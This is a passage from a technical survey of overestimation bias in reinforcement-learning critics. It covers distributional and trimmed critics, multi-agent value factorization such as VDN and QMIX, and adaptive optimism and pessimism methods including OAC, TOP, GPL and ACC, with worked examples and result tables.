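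But smaller updates also remove errors more slowly. If every target adds a constant bias b, dividing by σ² only slows the error's approach to its usual limit of b/(1 − γ), as a lower learning rate would. The experiments also used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradients, so dividing all gradients by the same σ² would make little difference. A more plausible benefit is that noisy targets get less weight than reliable ones. The estimates then fluctuate less, which can reduce b.

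DSAC also keeps σ at 1 or above, because the formula predicts more bias than usual when σ is below 1. Whether σ exceeds 1 depends on the units of the reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten changes how the method behaves.

The measurements support the claim better than the derivation does. Duan and colleagues compared DSAC with versions of SAC that differed only in how they trained the critic. This table gives the average bias as a percentage of the true value in the second half of training, over five runs:

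| Critic | Humanoid | Ant | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary critic | +15.9% | +9.2% | +943.8% | +1.6% |
| DSAC | +5.3% | +3.5% | +17.7% | −0.3% |
| Lower of two critics (SAC) | −10.2% | −4.1% | −1.5% | −1.0% |
| Double Q-learning | −4.6% | −16.7% | −12.8% | −0.3% |

DSAC overestimated much less than a single ordinary critic, but it still overestimated on three of the four tasks. It had the highest return on all four, even on Walker2d, where SAC's value estimates were much more accurate.

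### When trimming removes luck instead of error

The main objection to TQC is that a high atom may be a correct prediction of a lucky outcome. Suppose both critics predict 9, 10, 11, 26 and 28, and both are right. The true mean is 16.8, but dropping the top two of the ten pooled atoms gives an estimate of 14. The agent will then prefer an action with a certain return of 15, even though that action is worth 1.8 less. More data won't help, because the spread is in the returns themselves. Trimming also can't correct an overestimate that all the atoms share. If every atom of both critics is 20 and the return is always 15, the estimate stays at 20.

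Bootstrapping increases TQC's penalty on random returns, because TQC trims the target distribution again at every step. For example, an episode might consist of a series of moves with no reward, followed by a final coin toss that gives a reward of 0 or 100. If the critics learn their targets perfectly and we ignore discounting and entropy, the share of zeros in the distribution is divided by 0.92 each time TQC drops the top 8%. The value falls from 50 at the toss to 45.7 one step earlier, 24.1 five steps earlier and zero nine steps earlier.

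The MuJoCo tasks hardly test this objection because their simulated physics is nearly deterministic. Much of the spread that TQC trims in these tasks must come from the policy's random actions, changing targets and disagreement between critics. Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how aleatoric uncertainty relates to overestimation.

### Penalizing randomness on purpose

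Özalp takes the opposite view in his 2026 work on Stochastic Actor-Critic (STAC), arguing for a penalty on randomness in the targets rather than on epistemic uncertainty. As the actor changes, it keeps exploiting new errors in the critic, so the targets vary unpredictably even in a deterministic task. A distributional critic learns this variation as if it were randomness. Epistemic uncertainty is high for actions the agent has rarely tried, so penalizing it discourages exploration.

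STAC's single critic predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its target is

y = r + γ[μ(s′, a′) − βσ(s′, a′) − T ln π(a′ | s′)].

Here β sets the degree of pessimism. The next state contributes one number instead of a distribution, so σ covers only the randomness of a single step. In the coin-toss example, σ is 50 for the toss and zero for every earlier move. With β = 0.25, all the earlier moves get a value of 37.5. STAC still penalizes randomness, but it penalizes each gamble only once, while TQC penalizes the same gamble again at every step.

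The theory behind STAC does not fully resolve the objection. Özalp derives the overestimation by applying a soft maximum to random draws from the critic's distribution. The actor, however, uses the critic's mean and standard deviation σ to choose an action before the random outcome occurs. If the critic's mean is correct, the actor has no error to exploit. The argument therefore holds only to the extent that σ also reflects the critic's errors.

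In experiments on nine tasks, STAC beat a variant that replaced this penalty with the lower of two critics on eight. The comparison favours STAC somewhat, because Özalp chose its pessimism and dropout settings for each task. The best β varied greatly, as these scores with fixed dropout show:

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
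| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| LunarLander, strong wind | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |
| BipedalWalker, hard terrain | 62 | 119 | 43 | 0 | −60 |

The last two tasks are random by design, and strong pessimism ruined performance on both, as the objection predicts. But performance on the ordinary BipedalWalker task, which also has random terrain, was best at 0.375, and performance on HalfCheetah was best with no pessimism. Environmental randomness is therefore only part of the explanation.

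In another test, the agent had to move a point to a goal on the other side of a zone that carried a small chance of a large penalty. The route with the highest average return went straight through the zone. With higher values of β, the agent went around it. Özalp presents this as useful caution, but it also shows that the correction can change which policy the agent learns. He ran only one seed for each β.

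*Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* describes an algorithm that draws ten possible returns from each of two critics, pools them and drops the top 25%. It makes ten critic updates per environment step, which leaves errors little time to fade. In an ablation without the trimming, performance became much worse. Trimming was the algorithm's only direct correction for overestimation, so the ablation shows that some correction was necessary, but not that trimming returns works better than a penalty based only on disagreement between the critics. The right amount of trimming again depended on the task, since the algorithm dropped only 5% in a simple navigation problem.

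### Classification losses and value accuracy

Some critics use bins without trying to predict the distribution of returns. HL-Gauss, which Imani and White introduced in 2018, centres a bell curve on an ordinary target y. The share of the curve inside each bin becomes that bin's target probability. The critic learns these probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, and its Q-value is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The designer chooses the width of the bell curve, so the width does not measure how random the returns are.

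The HL-Gauss loss does not correct a biased target. If targets average 12 when the true value is 10, a critic that fits them perfectly will estimate about 12 with either HL-Gauss or squared error. Any gain in accuracy has to come from easier or more stable training.

The choice of range can add errors. If a target lies exactly at the upper limit, half the bell curve falls outside the range, and the mean of the remaining half is 0.8 standard deviations below the target. A wider range avoids this but makes the bins coarser. A fixed range also limits the damage from diverging values, because no estimate can fall outside it.

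Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm learn the range covered by the critic's bins during training. They added HL-Gauss to TD3 on 11 control tasks, using 128 bins and either a fixed range from −100 to 100 or a learned one. The learned range did about as well as the fixed one on most tasks and clearly better on some humanoid tasks. On a finger-turning task and a hopping task, neither version clearly beat ordinary TD3, and some results were worse. The loss needed a penalty on the width of the range, because the algorithm could otherwise make its task trivial by widening the bins until every target fell into the same one.

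*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the plain categorical cross-entropy loss has a bias that prevents accurate value estimates. It proposes a reformulated loss that uses the exact target as well as the bins.

The clearest evidence of better accuracy comes from the language-model critics in *Start Classifying*, whose targets contain no maximum. Training with HL-Gauss instead of squared error lowered the Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, by 19%. For unfinished answers with a chance of success below 50%, where overestimation was worst, the score fell from 0.296 to 0.121.

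The encoding of the targets affected the trained models' accuracy on maths problems. Average accuracy was 15.9% with squared error and 18.7% with HL-Gauss. Splitting each target between the two nearest bins gave 17.6%, but putting all of it in the nearest bin gave 14.9%. A critic with two classes, success and failure, reached 15.5%, so classification alone did not improve average accuracy.

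## Very large action sets and teams of agents

Ten agents with ten choices each have ten billion joint actions, and computing a Q-learning target requires finding the highest value among them. No practical network can output that many values, and most joint actions never occur in the data. A single robot with many motors poses the same problem, because each action combines a setting for every motor.

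Increasing the number of joint actions alone raises the bias only slowly. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual upper bound for normal errors to N agents with A actions each. If every joint action has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by at most σ√(2N ln A) on average. With ten actions per agent, this bound is 2.1σ for one agent and 6.8σ for ten.

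Adding agents increases overestimation even less when the errors are bounded. Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, consider estimates spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. With ten actions per agent, the highest estimate averages 0.91 for one agent and 0.99 for two, and it can never exceed 1.

The methods that make large teams practical can produce much larger errors, because they build the team's value from separate values for each agent.

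### Maximizing agent by agent

This approach is called value factorization. The simplest version, from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), is known as VDN. It adds up one value per agent:

Q_tot(s, a₁, …, a_N) = Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Q_N(s, a_N).

The agents receive only a shared team reward, and training adjusts their individual values so that the sum fits the target. To find the best joint action, each agent picks its own best action. Ten agents with ten actions each then compare 100 values in total instead of ten billion.

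*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, which replaces the sum with a mixing network. The mixer can be any function whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. To guarantee this, another network generates non-negative weights for the mixer from the state. The mixer can use the whole state during training, but afterwards each agent needs only its own observations to act.

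Suppose the first agent values its two actions at 3 and 5, and the second values its actions at 2 and 1. VDN's best total is 5 + 2 = 7. A QMIX mixer might not compute a sum, but its output is still highest for 5 and 2, because lowering either value cannot raise the output.

### How the errors add up

The same shortcut adds every agent's overestimate to the team's value. If an agent has ten equally good actions, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, its highest estimate is 1.54σ too high on average. With ten such agents, VDN's target is too high by an average of 10 × 1.54σ = 15.4σ, before discounting. This holds even if errors are correlated between agents, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

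VDN's bias of 15.4σ is more than twice the ceiling of 6.8σ for unfactored values, but VDN's joint estimates have larger errors in this comparison, because a sum of ten independent errors has a standard deviation of 3.16σ. If the estimate for each joint action had a standard deviation of σ both with and without factorization, VDN's bias would be 4.9σ, compared with about 6.4σ for ten billion independent estimates. Factorization thus increases the bias only if it doesn't make each agent's values accurate enough to offset the summing of their errors.

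### How a mixing network magnifies errors

In QMIX, the effect of an agent's error also depends on the mixer's slope, which is how much the team's value rises when that agent's value rises by 1. In *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an earlier result by Gan and colleagues that if all slopes lie between l and L, the team's bias lies between l times and L times the sum of the agents' biases. With a slope of 3 for every agent, the 15.4σ becomes 46σ. A steep mixer does no harm if the agents' values and errors are correspondingly small, but it is dangerous if the slopes and the agents' values grow together.

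Yang and colleagues analyse one training step towards a target that is too high by Δ. They start from correct values, leave the mixer fixed and treat each agent's value as a separately adjustable number:

1. With learning rate α and slope kᵢ, the step raises agent i's value by 2αΔkᵢ.
2. The mixer multiplies that increase by kᵢ again.
3. The team's value therefore rises by about 2αΔ(k₁² + … + k_N²).

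For ten agents and a learning rate of 0.01, the team's value moves 20% of the way to the false target if every slope is 1, 80% if every slope is 2, and 180% if every slope is 3, which overshoots the target. The squared term makes the team's value follow inflated targets faster and can make the steps unstable, but it doesn't create a bias by itself, because steeper slopes would also speed up the correction of an existing error.

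QMIX's slopes also tend to increase as the agents' values increase, because of the shape of the activation function in the mixer's hidden units. The slopes have an upper limit when the weights are fixed, but training can increase the weights too.

### Runaway values in a predator-prey game

Pan and colleagues observed overestimation in a simulated chase where three slow predators had to surround a faster prey. They trained the prey first, then trained the predators with QMIX, using Double DQN targets. The value estimates grew without bound and performance collapsed. The slopes and weights of QMIX's mixing network also kept growing.

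Correcting only the agents' values or only the mixer's slopes failed, and so did using both corrections together. Clipped double Q-learning for each agent's values slowed their growth, but the mixer's slopes kept rising. A penalty on the slopes restrained them early in training, but the agents' values grew instead.

Their own method, RES, acts on the team's value directly. It has two parts, and the first is a penalty for departing from the discounted return R that the agents actually collected after the stored action. The penalty has the same effect as changing the target from y to

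(y + λR)/(1 + λ),

where λ sets its strength. If R is correct on average and every maximum adds a bias of b, the accumulated error approaches b/(1 + λ − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 100b without the penalty, 17b with the λ of 0.05 that Pan and colleagues used for the chase, and 2b with the 0.5 they used for another task. However, the stored returns come from older policies that were still exploring, so a strong penalty pulls the estimates towards what those policies earned. Results were sensitive to λ, and large values slowed learning.

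The second part replaces the maximum with a Boltzmann average. Averaging over all joint actions would be slow and include many unreliable estimates, so RES averages only over the best joint action and those that differ from it in one agent's action. With ten agents and ten actions each, that is at most 100 joint actions.

With the penalty alone, the values stopped exploding but remained too high. Adding the softmax removed the remaining overestimation, which Pan and colleagues measured by running the greedy policy from 100 sampled states. Training with this restricted softmax took 5.2 hours, compared with 4.8 for QMIX and 10.7 for a softmax over every joint action. It also gave better returns than the full softmax. Applying a softmax to each agent's values separately made the estimates much too low.

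Over five seeds, RES outperformed six other algorithms on three of four small team tasks and matched the best on the fourth. It also won more often than QMIX on all four maps tested in StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit in a battle.

### Ensembles and a restrained mixer

DEMAR, an algorithm by Yang and colleagues, extends REDQ's minimum over randomly chosen critics to teams, at both the agent level and the mixer level. It can train several value networks for each agent and several mixers, and it takes the lowest estimate from a random subset at each level. It also penalizes the absolute size of the mixers' weights and biases, which keeps the mixers' slopes small.

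Yang and colleagues tested DEMAR on three small team tasks, with five runs each, and on four StarCraft maps, with six runs each. On the StarCraft maps, they added random noise of up to 0.02 to every feature of the agents' observations and the game state, which greatly increased QMIX's overestimation. DEMAR was the only method that learned stably on all seven tasks. On a map with five marines against six, neither the ensemble nor the mixer penalty was enough on its own.

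In six of the seven tasks, including that map, the best configuration had only one value network per agent. All the mixers therefore received the same inflated values from the agents, and taking the minimum could correct only errors on which the mixers disagreed. The best configuration used the second level of the ensemble, with multiple value networks per agent, only in the task with the most severe overestimation.

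| Correction | Part it acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped double Q-learning for each agent | Agents' values | Mixer slopes kept growing |
| Penalty on slopes | Mixer | Agents' values grew instead |
| RES, penalty towards returns | Team's value | Stopped the runaway growth |
| RES, softmax | Maximum over joint actions | Removed the remaining bias |
| DEMAR, several networks per agent | Agents' values | Used in one task of seven |
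| DEMAR, several mixers and a weight penalty | Mixer | Both needed on the five-against-six map |

The comparison with Pan and colleagues' method is incomplete. Yang and colleagues tested it with the softmax but without the penalty that pulls value estimates towards returns, even though Pan and colleagues had found that penalty critical for stability. DEMAR also has five settings to tune for each task.

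QSIM uses the same set of near-greedy joint actions as RES but weights them differently. RES uses a softmax, which gives the most weight to the highest estimates, and these are also the most likely to be too high. QSIM instead trains a network to predict what the agents will observe next, and gives more weight to actions whose learned representations resemble the greedy action's. The weights therefore don't depend directly on the value estimates. Li and colleagues report better performance and less overestimation with several factorization methods. However, a value network may make similar errors for similar actions, and averaging them would then cancel less of the error.

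### One robot as a team of motors

*Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) applies factorization to a single agent by treating each dimension of its action as a team member. Its Decoupled Q-Networks (DecQN) allow each motor only a few settings, such as full reverse, off and full forward. With those three settings, a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions has about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ possible actions, but the network outputs only 114 values. DecQN has no actor, but it performed about as well as leading actor-critic methods.

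DecQN averages the values of the separate action dimensions instead of adding them. Ireland and Montana (2024), in *REValueD*, calculate the bias for independent errors uniformly distributed between −b and b. With three settings per dimension, the maximum in each dimension is too high by 0.5b on average, and so is the mean of these maxima. A sum over 38 dimensions would be too high by 19b on average, and a single maximum over all the joint actions by almost b.

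These figures assume that the individual errors are equally large in all three cases. But to represent the same total, each value in a mean of 38 values has to be 38 times as large as it would be in a sum. If the errors grew in proportion, the mean would have the same bias as the sum. In experiments, the version with a sum generally performed worse, which suggests that the errors don't grow that much.

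Ireland and Montana also prove that averaging over dimensions, as DecQN does, makes the target more variable than taking one maximum over all joint actions. The result depends on the errors being bounded, because the maximum of so many bounded errors is almost always close to their upper limit, b. With normal errors of standard deviation σ and 38 dimensions, the single maximum is more variable, with a variance of about 0.020σ² compared with 0.015σ² for DecQN.

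REValueD averages ten critics' values for each setting before taking the maximum. This reduces both the variance and the bias, which falls from 0.5b to about 0.15b with three settings. A theorem in the paper states that the bias is unchanged, but its proof averages the critics' separate maxima instead. REValueD also limits changes to each dimension's values when the overall error is large, so a good setting for one motor loses less value when exploration picks a bad setting for another.

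These are average scores over ten seeds:

| Task | DecQN | With ensemble | REValueD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, stand | 605 | 833 | 916 |
| Humanoid, walk | 671 | 818 | 874 |
| Humanoid, run | 417 | 478 | 535 |
| Dog, walk | 641 | 820 | 862 |
| Dog, trot | 856 | 878 | 902 |
| Dog, run | 626 | 751 | 821 |

The ensemble accounts for more than half of the gain on five of the six tasks. Ireland and Montana attribute its benefit to lower variance, but lower bias could have contributed too. Larger ensembles helped most on the hardest task, the running dog, where fifteen critics scored 835 and one scored 676. On a simpler walking robot, three critics were enough. REValueD took about 25% longer to train than DecQN.

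### Maximizing over a random subset

Some large action sets have no separate parts to factorize. In *Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces*, Fourati, Aggarwal and Alouini (2024) take the maximum over a random sample of about ln n of the n actions, both when acting and when computing targets. For 1,000 actions, the sample contains about seven.

Taking the maximum over a smaller sample of actions reduces overestimation because there are fewer estimates that could have large positive errors. If all 1,000 actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is 3.24σ too high on average, compared with 1.35σ for the highest of seven.

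A random sample of seven from 1,000 actions includes any particular action only 0.7% of the time. If one action is worth 10 and the other 999 are worth 0, the sample's maximum averages 0.07, even with perfect estimates. When values are spread evenly over a range, the sample's maximum falls short of the true maximum by about an eighth of that range on average. More training doesn't remove this error. Fourati and colleagues prove that the method converges to the optimal values for an agent that can choose only from a new random subset of actions at each step.

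To miss fewer good actions, the agent adds some recently chosen actions to the sample. If the best of n actions stays the same, the agent should find it after about n/ln n tries, or roughly 143 for 1,000 actions, and can then keep it in memory. The memory also brings back some of the maximization bias, since an action can enter it through a chance overestimate of its value. The convergence proof doesn't cover targets that use the memory.

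The main benefit of sampling is speed. With 1,000 actions, a step on a pendulum-balancing task took 0.003 seconds instead of 0.18. With 4,096 actions on HalfCheetah, 100,000 steps took about 2 hours instead of 17, and returns were comparable. On the pendulum, the sampled version of DQN also reached the best return in fewer steps than ordinary DQN.

Fourati and colleagues attribute such gains partly to less overestimation and partly to better exploration, but they didn't compare the estimates with true returns. On the pendulum, the sampled maximum soon came close to the full maximum, so any reduction in bias there must have occurred mainly early in training.

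### When the factorization cannot fit the true values

Factorized values can also be wrong without any noise. Suppose a plant has two broken machines, and either one is enough to keep it running, which is worth 10. Each of two agents can repair one machine at a cost of 3. The table compares the true values with the closest fits possible for a sum and for a monotonic mixer, if all four joint actions are equally common in the data:

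| Joint action | True value | Best sum | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither repairs | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Only one repairs | 7 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Both repair | 4 | 6.5 | 6 |

VDN and QMIX both require an agent's ranking of its own actions to be the same whatever the other agents do. This requirement fails in a game where each of two agents should repair only if the other doesn't. VDN would have both agents repair and would overestimate the result by 2.5, while QMIX could not distinguish one repair from two. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses a repair game of this kind to show the limits of both methods. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that QMIX may be unable to approximate the true team value in some problems.

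Less noise would reduce maximization bias but would leave the errors in this table unchanged. The two faults also need different remedies. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) extends what QMIX can learn by giving better joint actions more weight in training, but Pan and colleagues found that its overestimation still grew rapidly in the predator-prey game. An algorithm with an unfactored critic, which doesn't have QMIX's restriction on the values it can represent, overestimated in that game too.

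A restricted factorization can be good enough with the right training data. Seyde and colleagues tested DecQN on a two-step game in which the first agent's first move determines the payoffs for the second step. DecQN could not learn the correct values when the agents always acted at random, but when they did so only half the time, it learned accurate values for the actions close to the best policy and solved the game.

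## Optimism against pessimism in value estimates

Most corrections for overestimation lower the agent's value estimates, and several can lower them too far. How far to lower them depends partly on what the agent will do next. A low value for an unfamiliar action discourages the agent from trying it, which may prevent a mistake but also makes the agent less likely to collect the data that would show whether the action is a bad one.

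### One scale for the corrections

Many corrections fit the rule already introduced for clipped double critics,

M − βS,

where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the critics' estimates and β is the degree of pessimism. The match is exact with two critics but only approximate with more. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, the rules from earlier sections correspond on average to these values:

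| Rule | β |
|---|---|
| Higher of two critics | −1 |
| Mean of any number of critics | 0 |
| WD3, a mixture of minimum and mean | 0.45 |
| REDQ, lower of two critics drawn from ten | about 0.6 |
| Lower of two critics (TD3, SAC) | 1 |
| Lowest of ten critics | about 1.7 |

Double Q-learning doesn't fit on this scale from optimism to pessimism, because it uses one estimate to choose an action and another to evaluate it. TQC doesn't fit either, since it trims the spread of returns as well as the disagreement between critics.

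Setting β to 1 can make an agent keep choosing the worse of two actions. Suppose two critics estimate 0.2 and 1.8 for an action A worth 1, and 0.4 and 0.6 for an action B worth 0.5. The mean estimate is correct for both actions, but the disagreement S is 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. At β = 1, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.4, so an agent that acts greedily on these scores picks B. New data then bring the critics closer together on B, and its score rises towards 0.5. The agent never tries A, so A's score stays at 0.2 and the agent's preference for B grows.

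Any β below 0.71 would make the agent choose A. If A turned out to be worth only 0.3, the agent would lose 0.2 on each try until its estimates fell and it switched to B. The pessimistic agent loses 0.5 on every choice indefinitely.

### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

Many exploration methods therefore give uncertain actions a bonus, a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. Let U(a) be an upper bound on the true value μ(a) of each action, and let the agent choose the action with the highest bound. Then

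μ(best) ≤ U(best) ≤ U(chosen).

The agent therefore loses at most U(chosen) − μ(chosen), the amount by which it overrates the action it chose. Trying that action also gives the agent more data about it, so if the action is worse than it looked, the agent soon finds out. If the bonus shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of tries, a bonus of 0.8 after one try falls to 0.2 after sixteen.

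Accidental overestimation may not direct the agent towards unfamiliar actions. If two critics both estimate 5 for an action worth 1, the action gets no bonus for disagreement, even though both estimates are far too high. Accidental overestimation also does not necessarily fade with more data, as the roulette experiment showed.

Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that optimistic methods have had limited success with neural networks because their upper bound on the value has to stay above the true value while the estimation error stays small, and function approximation often leads to uncontrolled overestimation. Theorists usually study optimism in simpler settings. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, uses a critic that deliberately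 estimates an optimistic Q-function for the current policy in problems with a linear structure.

### Exploring with an upper bound

*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* describes two flaws in how TD3 and SAC explore. The first is pessimistic underexploration. If the lower of the two critics' estimates has a false peak, the actor moves there and its random variation shrinks, so the agent stops sampling the more distant actions that would correct the critics. The second is that the actor adds the same amount of noise on both sides of its preferred action, although it has usually just come from one side and has plenty of data there.

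The algorithm, OAC, keeps SAC's pessimistic targets and trains the actor on a lower bound, but uses a different policy to collect data. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute the upper bound M + βS, with a positive β, from SAC's two existing critics.
2. Find the direction in which a small change to the actor's mean action raises this bound fastest.
3. Shift the mean in that direction until the KL divergence from the actor's policy reaches a limit δ, and leave the amount of noise unchanged.
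4. Sample an action from the shifted policy and store the result.

For a one-dimensional action with standard deviation σ, the shift is σ√(2δ). Suppose that as the action increases, M falls at a rate of 1 and S rises at a rate of 2. With β = 1, the lower bound has a slope of −3, so training pushes the actor to the left. The upper bound has a slope of +1, so the agent explores to the right, where its critics' estimates differ more. With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, it samples actions around a point 0.09 to the right of the actor's mean.

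The optimistic values are never used in a target, so they can influence the critics only through the data the agent collects. This avoids the main danger of optimism, that bootstrapping would pass the bonus on to earlier states.

OAC performed somewhat better than SAC on Ant and reached a leading final score on Hopper, but only matched SAC on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah results varied too much to support a conclusion. On Humanoid, with four training steps per iteration, OAC scored 5,033 ± 147, about 10% higher than SAC's 4,586 ± 117. However, the two runs used slightly different update rates for the target networks.

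A further test of Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) shifted the exploration policy using the lower bound on value instead of the upper one. The agent still explored in a preferred direction, but without optimism. Performance fell on Humanoid and changed little or not at all on other tasks, so the evidence for optimism itself comes mostly from one task. A likely weakness of OAC is that it measures uncertainty by how much two critics disagree, even though both learn from identical targets.

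### When overestimation helps

Lan and colleagues adapted Sutton and Barto's two-state test to show that the same bias can help or harm. Going right from state A still ends the episode with a reward of 0, and going left still leads to state B. Each of the eight actions in B now gives a random reward within 1 of an average μ, which can be positive or negative. The agent picks a random action 10% of the time. Because only the rewards from B are random, overestimation makes going left look better than it is.

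They set μ to +0.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other, according to the figure. (The text gives ±1, but then every reward in B would have the same sign and the choice would be easy.) These are the results over 5,000 runs:

| Average reward in B | Best first move | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | Left | Fastest to learn it | Settled on a worse policy |
| −0.1 | Right | Learned it, but more slowly | Fastest to learn it |

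Maxmin Q-learning lowers its value estimates further as it adds critics. It moved towards the correct policy in both versions of the task, and it learned faster with more critics when going left was wrong.

Lan and colleagues attribute Double Q-learning's failure to underestimation, but the double estimator itself is unbiased when all actions are equally good, as the eight actions in B are. Data collection probably contributed. After some unlucky rewards, going left looks bad, so the agent visits B only through random moves and the low estimates persist. Overestimation would protect against this, but it would also lead to extra visits when B really is bad.

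Larger tasks also differ in which bias they favour. Moskovitz and colleagues trained an optimistic and a pessimistic version of one algorithm with ten seeds each. The optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic one on Hopper. Similarly, TQC worked best with no trimming on HalfCheetah and the most trimming on Hopper. One possible reason is that a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, while HalfCheetah continues whatever happens, so trying a bad action does less harm there.

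Greedier value estimates can also raise average returns but remain risky. Gao and colleagues tested VIAC, an actor-critic method with more aggressive value updates than SAC. It averaged a return of 5,022 over six Gym tasks, compared with 4,127 for SAC. But on Ant, its performance fell after 1.5 million steps while its value errors fluctuated strongly. Its final returns on that task had a standard deviation of 1,208 across runs, compared with 508 for SAC.

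### Letting episode returns choose

If the best β depends on the task, an agent could try several values during training. Moskovitz and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few options and learns to favour those that have given higher rewards. Their algorithm, TOP, uses the rewards from its episodes to choose between degrees of optimism. It applies the chosen setting to both the targets and the actor's training.

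TOP has two distributional critics and applies the correction separately to each quantile. Suppose the critics estimate the median return as 8 and 12, and the 90th percentile as 10 and 30. TOP then corrects the 90th percentile five times as much as the median, because the gap between the two estimates is five times as large.

The method needs no estimate of the true values, because it compares settings by the reward they bring. On Ant, switching did better than any fixed setting. But returns are noisy. If they have a standard deviation of 300 and one setting is better by 50, the agent needs about 290 episodes with each setting before the observed difference is likely to be twice its standard error, and a million steps contain only 1,000 full-length episodes. The effect of a setting is also delayed, because a target computed today changes the critics gradually, and the improvement may show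 up after the bandit has switched to another setting.

### Learning β from the critic's own errors

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the penalty without waiting for returns. They first ran simple extensions of SAC and found that the value bias differed between tasks, algorithms, stages of training and even random seeds. They conclude that no fixed penalty can keep the bias near zero.

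Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL) subtracts from the critics' mean estimate β times the average absolute gap between pairs of critics. With two critics, β = 0.5 gives the lower of the two estimates. Adding critics makes the average gap more precise without changing its expected size, whereas taking the minimum over more critics would lower the estimates further.

For each replayed transition, GPL then compares the critic's estimate for the stored action with the target, which uses the current actor's next action. The actor tends to choose actions that the critic overestimates, but it didn't choose the stored action by exploiting the current critic. GPL therefore assumes that the estimate for the stored action is right on average and treats any difference as bias in the target. If the estimates average 10, GPL raises β when the targets average 10.5 and lowers it when they average 9.5. The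 critic's training already computes these differences, so the adjustment adds almost no computation.

The assumption fails once the critic has absorbed the bias. Suppose every estimate is 10 too high and γ is 0.99. The targets are then 9.9 too high, so the targets minus the estimates come to −0.1. GPL would treat this as slight underestimation and reduce the penalty, although the values are far too high. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that bias can spread from the targets to the critic in this way. In their experiments, GPL still worked with a range of starting values of β and appeared to beat fixed penalties consistently.

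GPL combined with SAC reached a score of 5,000 on Humanoid in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than SAC and 2.5 times faster than REDQ. This version also used a larger ensemble and made more updates per step than ordinary SAC, and both changes were necessary.

A cleaner comparison used DrQv2, which learns from images. On 12 tasks, replacing only its clipped double Q-learning with GPL raised the average score after 1.5 million frames from 545 to 620. Cetin and Celiktutan then made the actor temporarily more optimistic than the targets by reducing the actor's β by an amount that shrank from 0.5 to zero during training. This raised the score to 640. Like OAC, this variant uses deliberate optimism only to choose actions.

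### Calibrating against observed returns

Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use recent returns to adjust how pessimistic the critics' targets are. Their method (ACC) makes this adjustment at the end of an episode, once the agent has taken at least 1,000 new steps. It subtracts the critics' estimates from the observed returns for roughly the last 5,000 state-action pairs. If the returns are lower, it makes the targets more pessimistic, and if they are higher, it makes them less so. The returns are used only for this adjustment, and the critics still learn from bootstrapped targets, which vary less than the returns.

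When applied to TQC, ACC varies the number of atoms dropped per critic between 0 and 5. On six Gym tasks with ten seeds each, it roughly matched the best fixed setting for each task, while no fixed setting did well on all six. The number of dropped atoms changed similarly across runs on the same task but very differently across tasks. Making four critic updates per step improved ACC on every task, but helped TD3 and SAC on some tasks and hurt them on others.

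The AdaTQC algorithm in *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* works similarly but uses only the sign of the bias. It drops one more atom after overestimation and one fewer after underestimation. Its main advantage is avoiding a search over settings, which would need about two full training runs on HalfCheetah, four on Humanoid and more than six on Ant to match one adaptive run.

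The same study also found cases where the less biased method performed worse. On Walker2d, an adaptive version of WD3 brought the average bias closer to zero than fixed settings of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 did, but all three gave higher returns. On the game Pixelcopter, adaptive Maxmin was less biased than fixed versions with four, six or eight critics but scored lower. The study's explanation is that the adaptive method applies one correction to every state, so overestimates in some states and underestimates in others can cancel out unnoticed.

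| Method | What changes β | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP | Rewards from episodes | Many episodes and a short list of settings | Noisy, delayed feedback |
| GPL | Targets minus estimates on replayed data | Correct average estimates for stored actions | Misses bias the critic has absorbed |
| ACC and AdaTQC | Estimates compared with recent returns | Fresh episodes from the current policy | Low average bias may not improve the policy |

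### Regularizing the network instead

All these methods change how critics' estimates enter the target. Nauman and colleagues asked whether it is more useful to change the networks that produce them. Their 64 versions of SAC combined at most one technique from each of three groups:

- corrections to the estimates: clipped double Q-learning, TOP or GPL;
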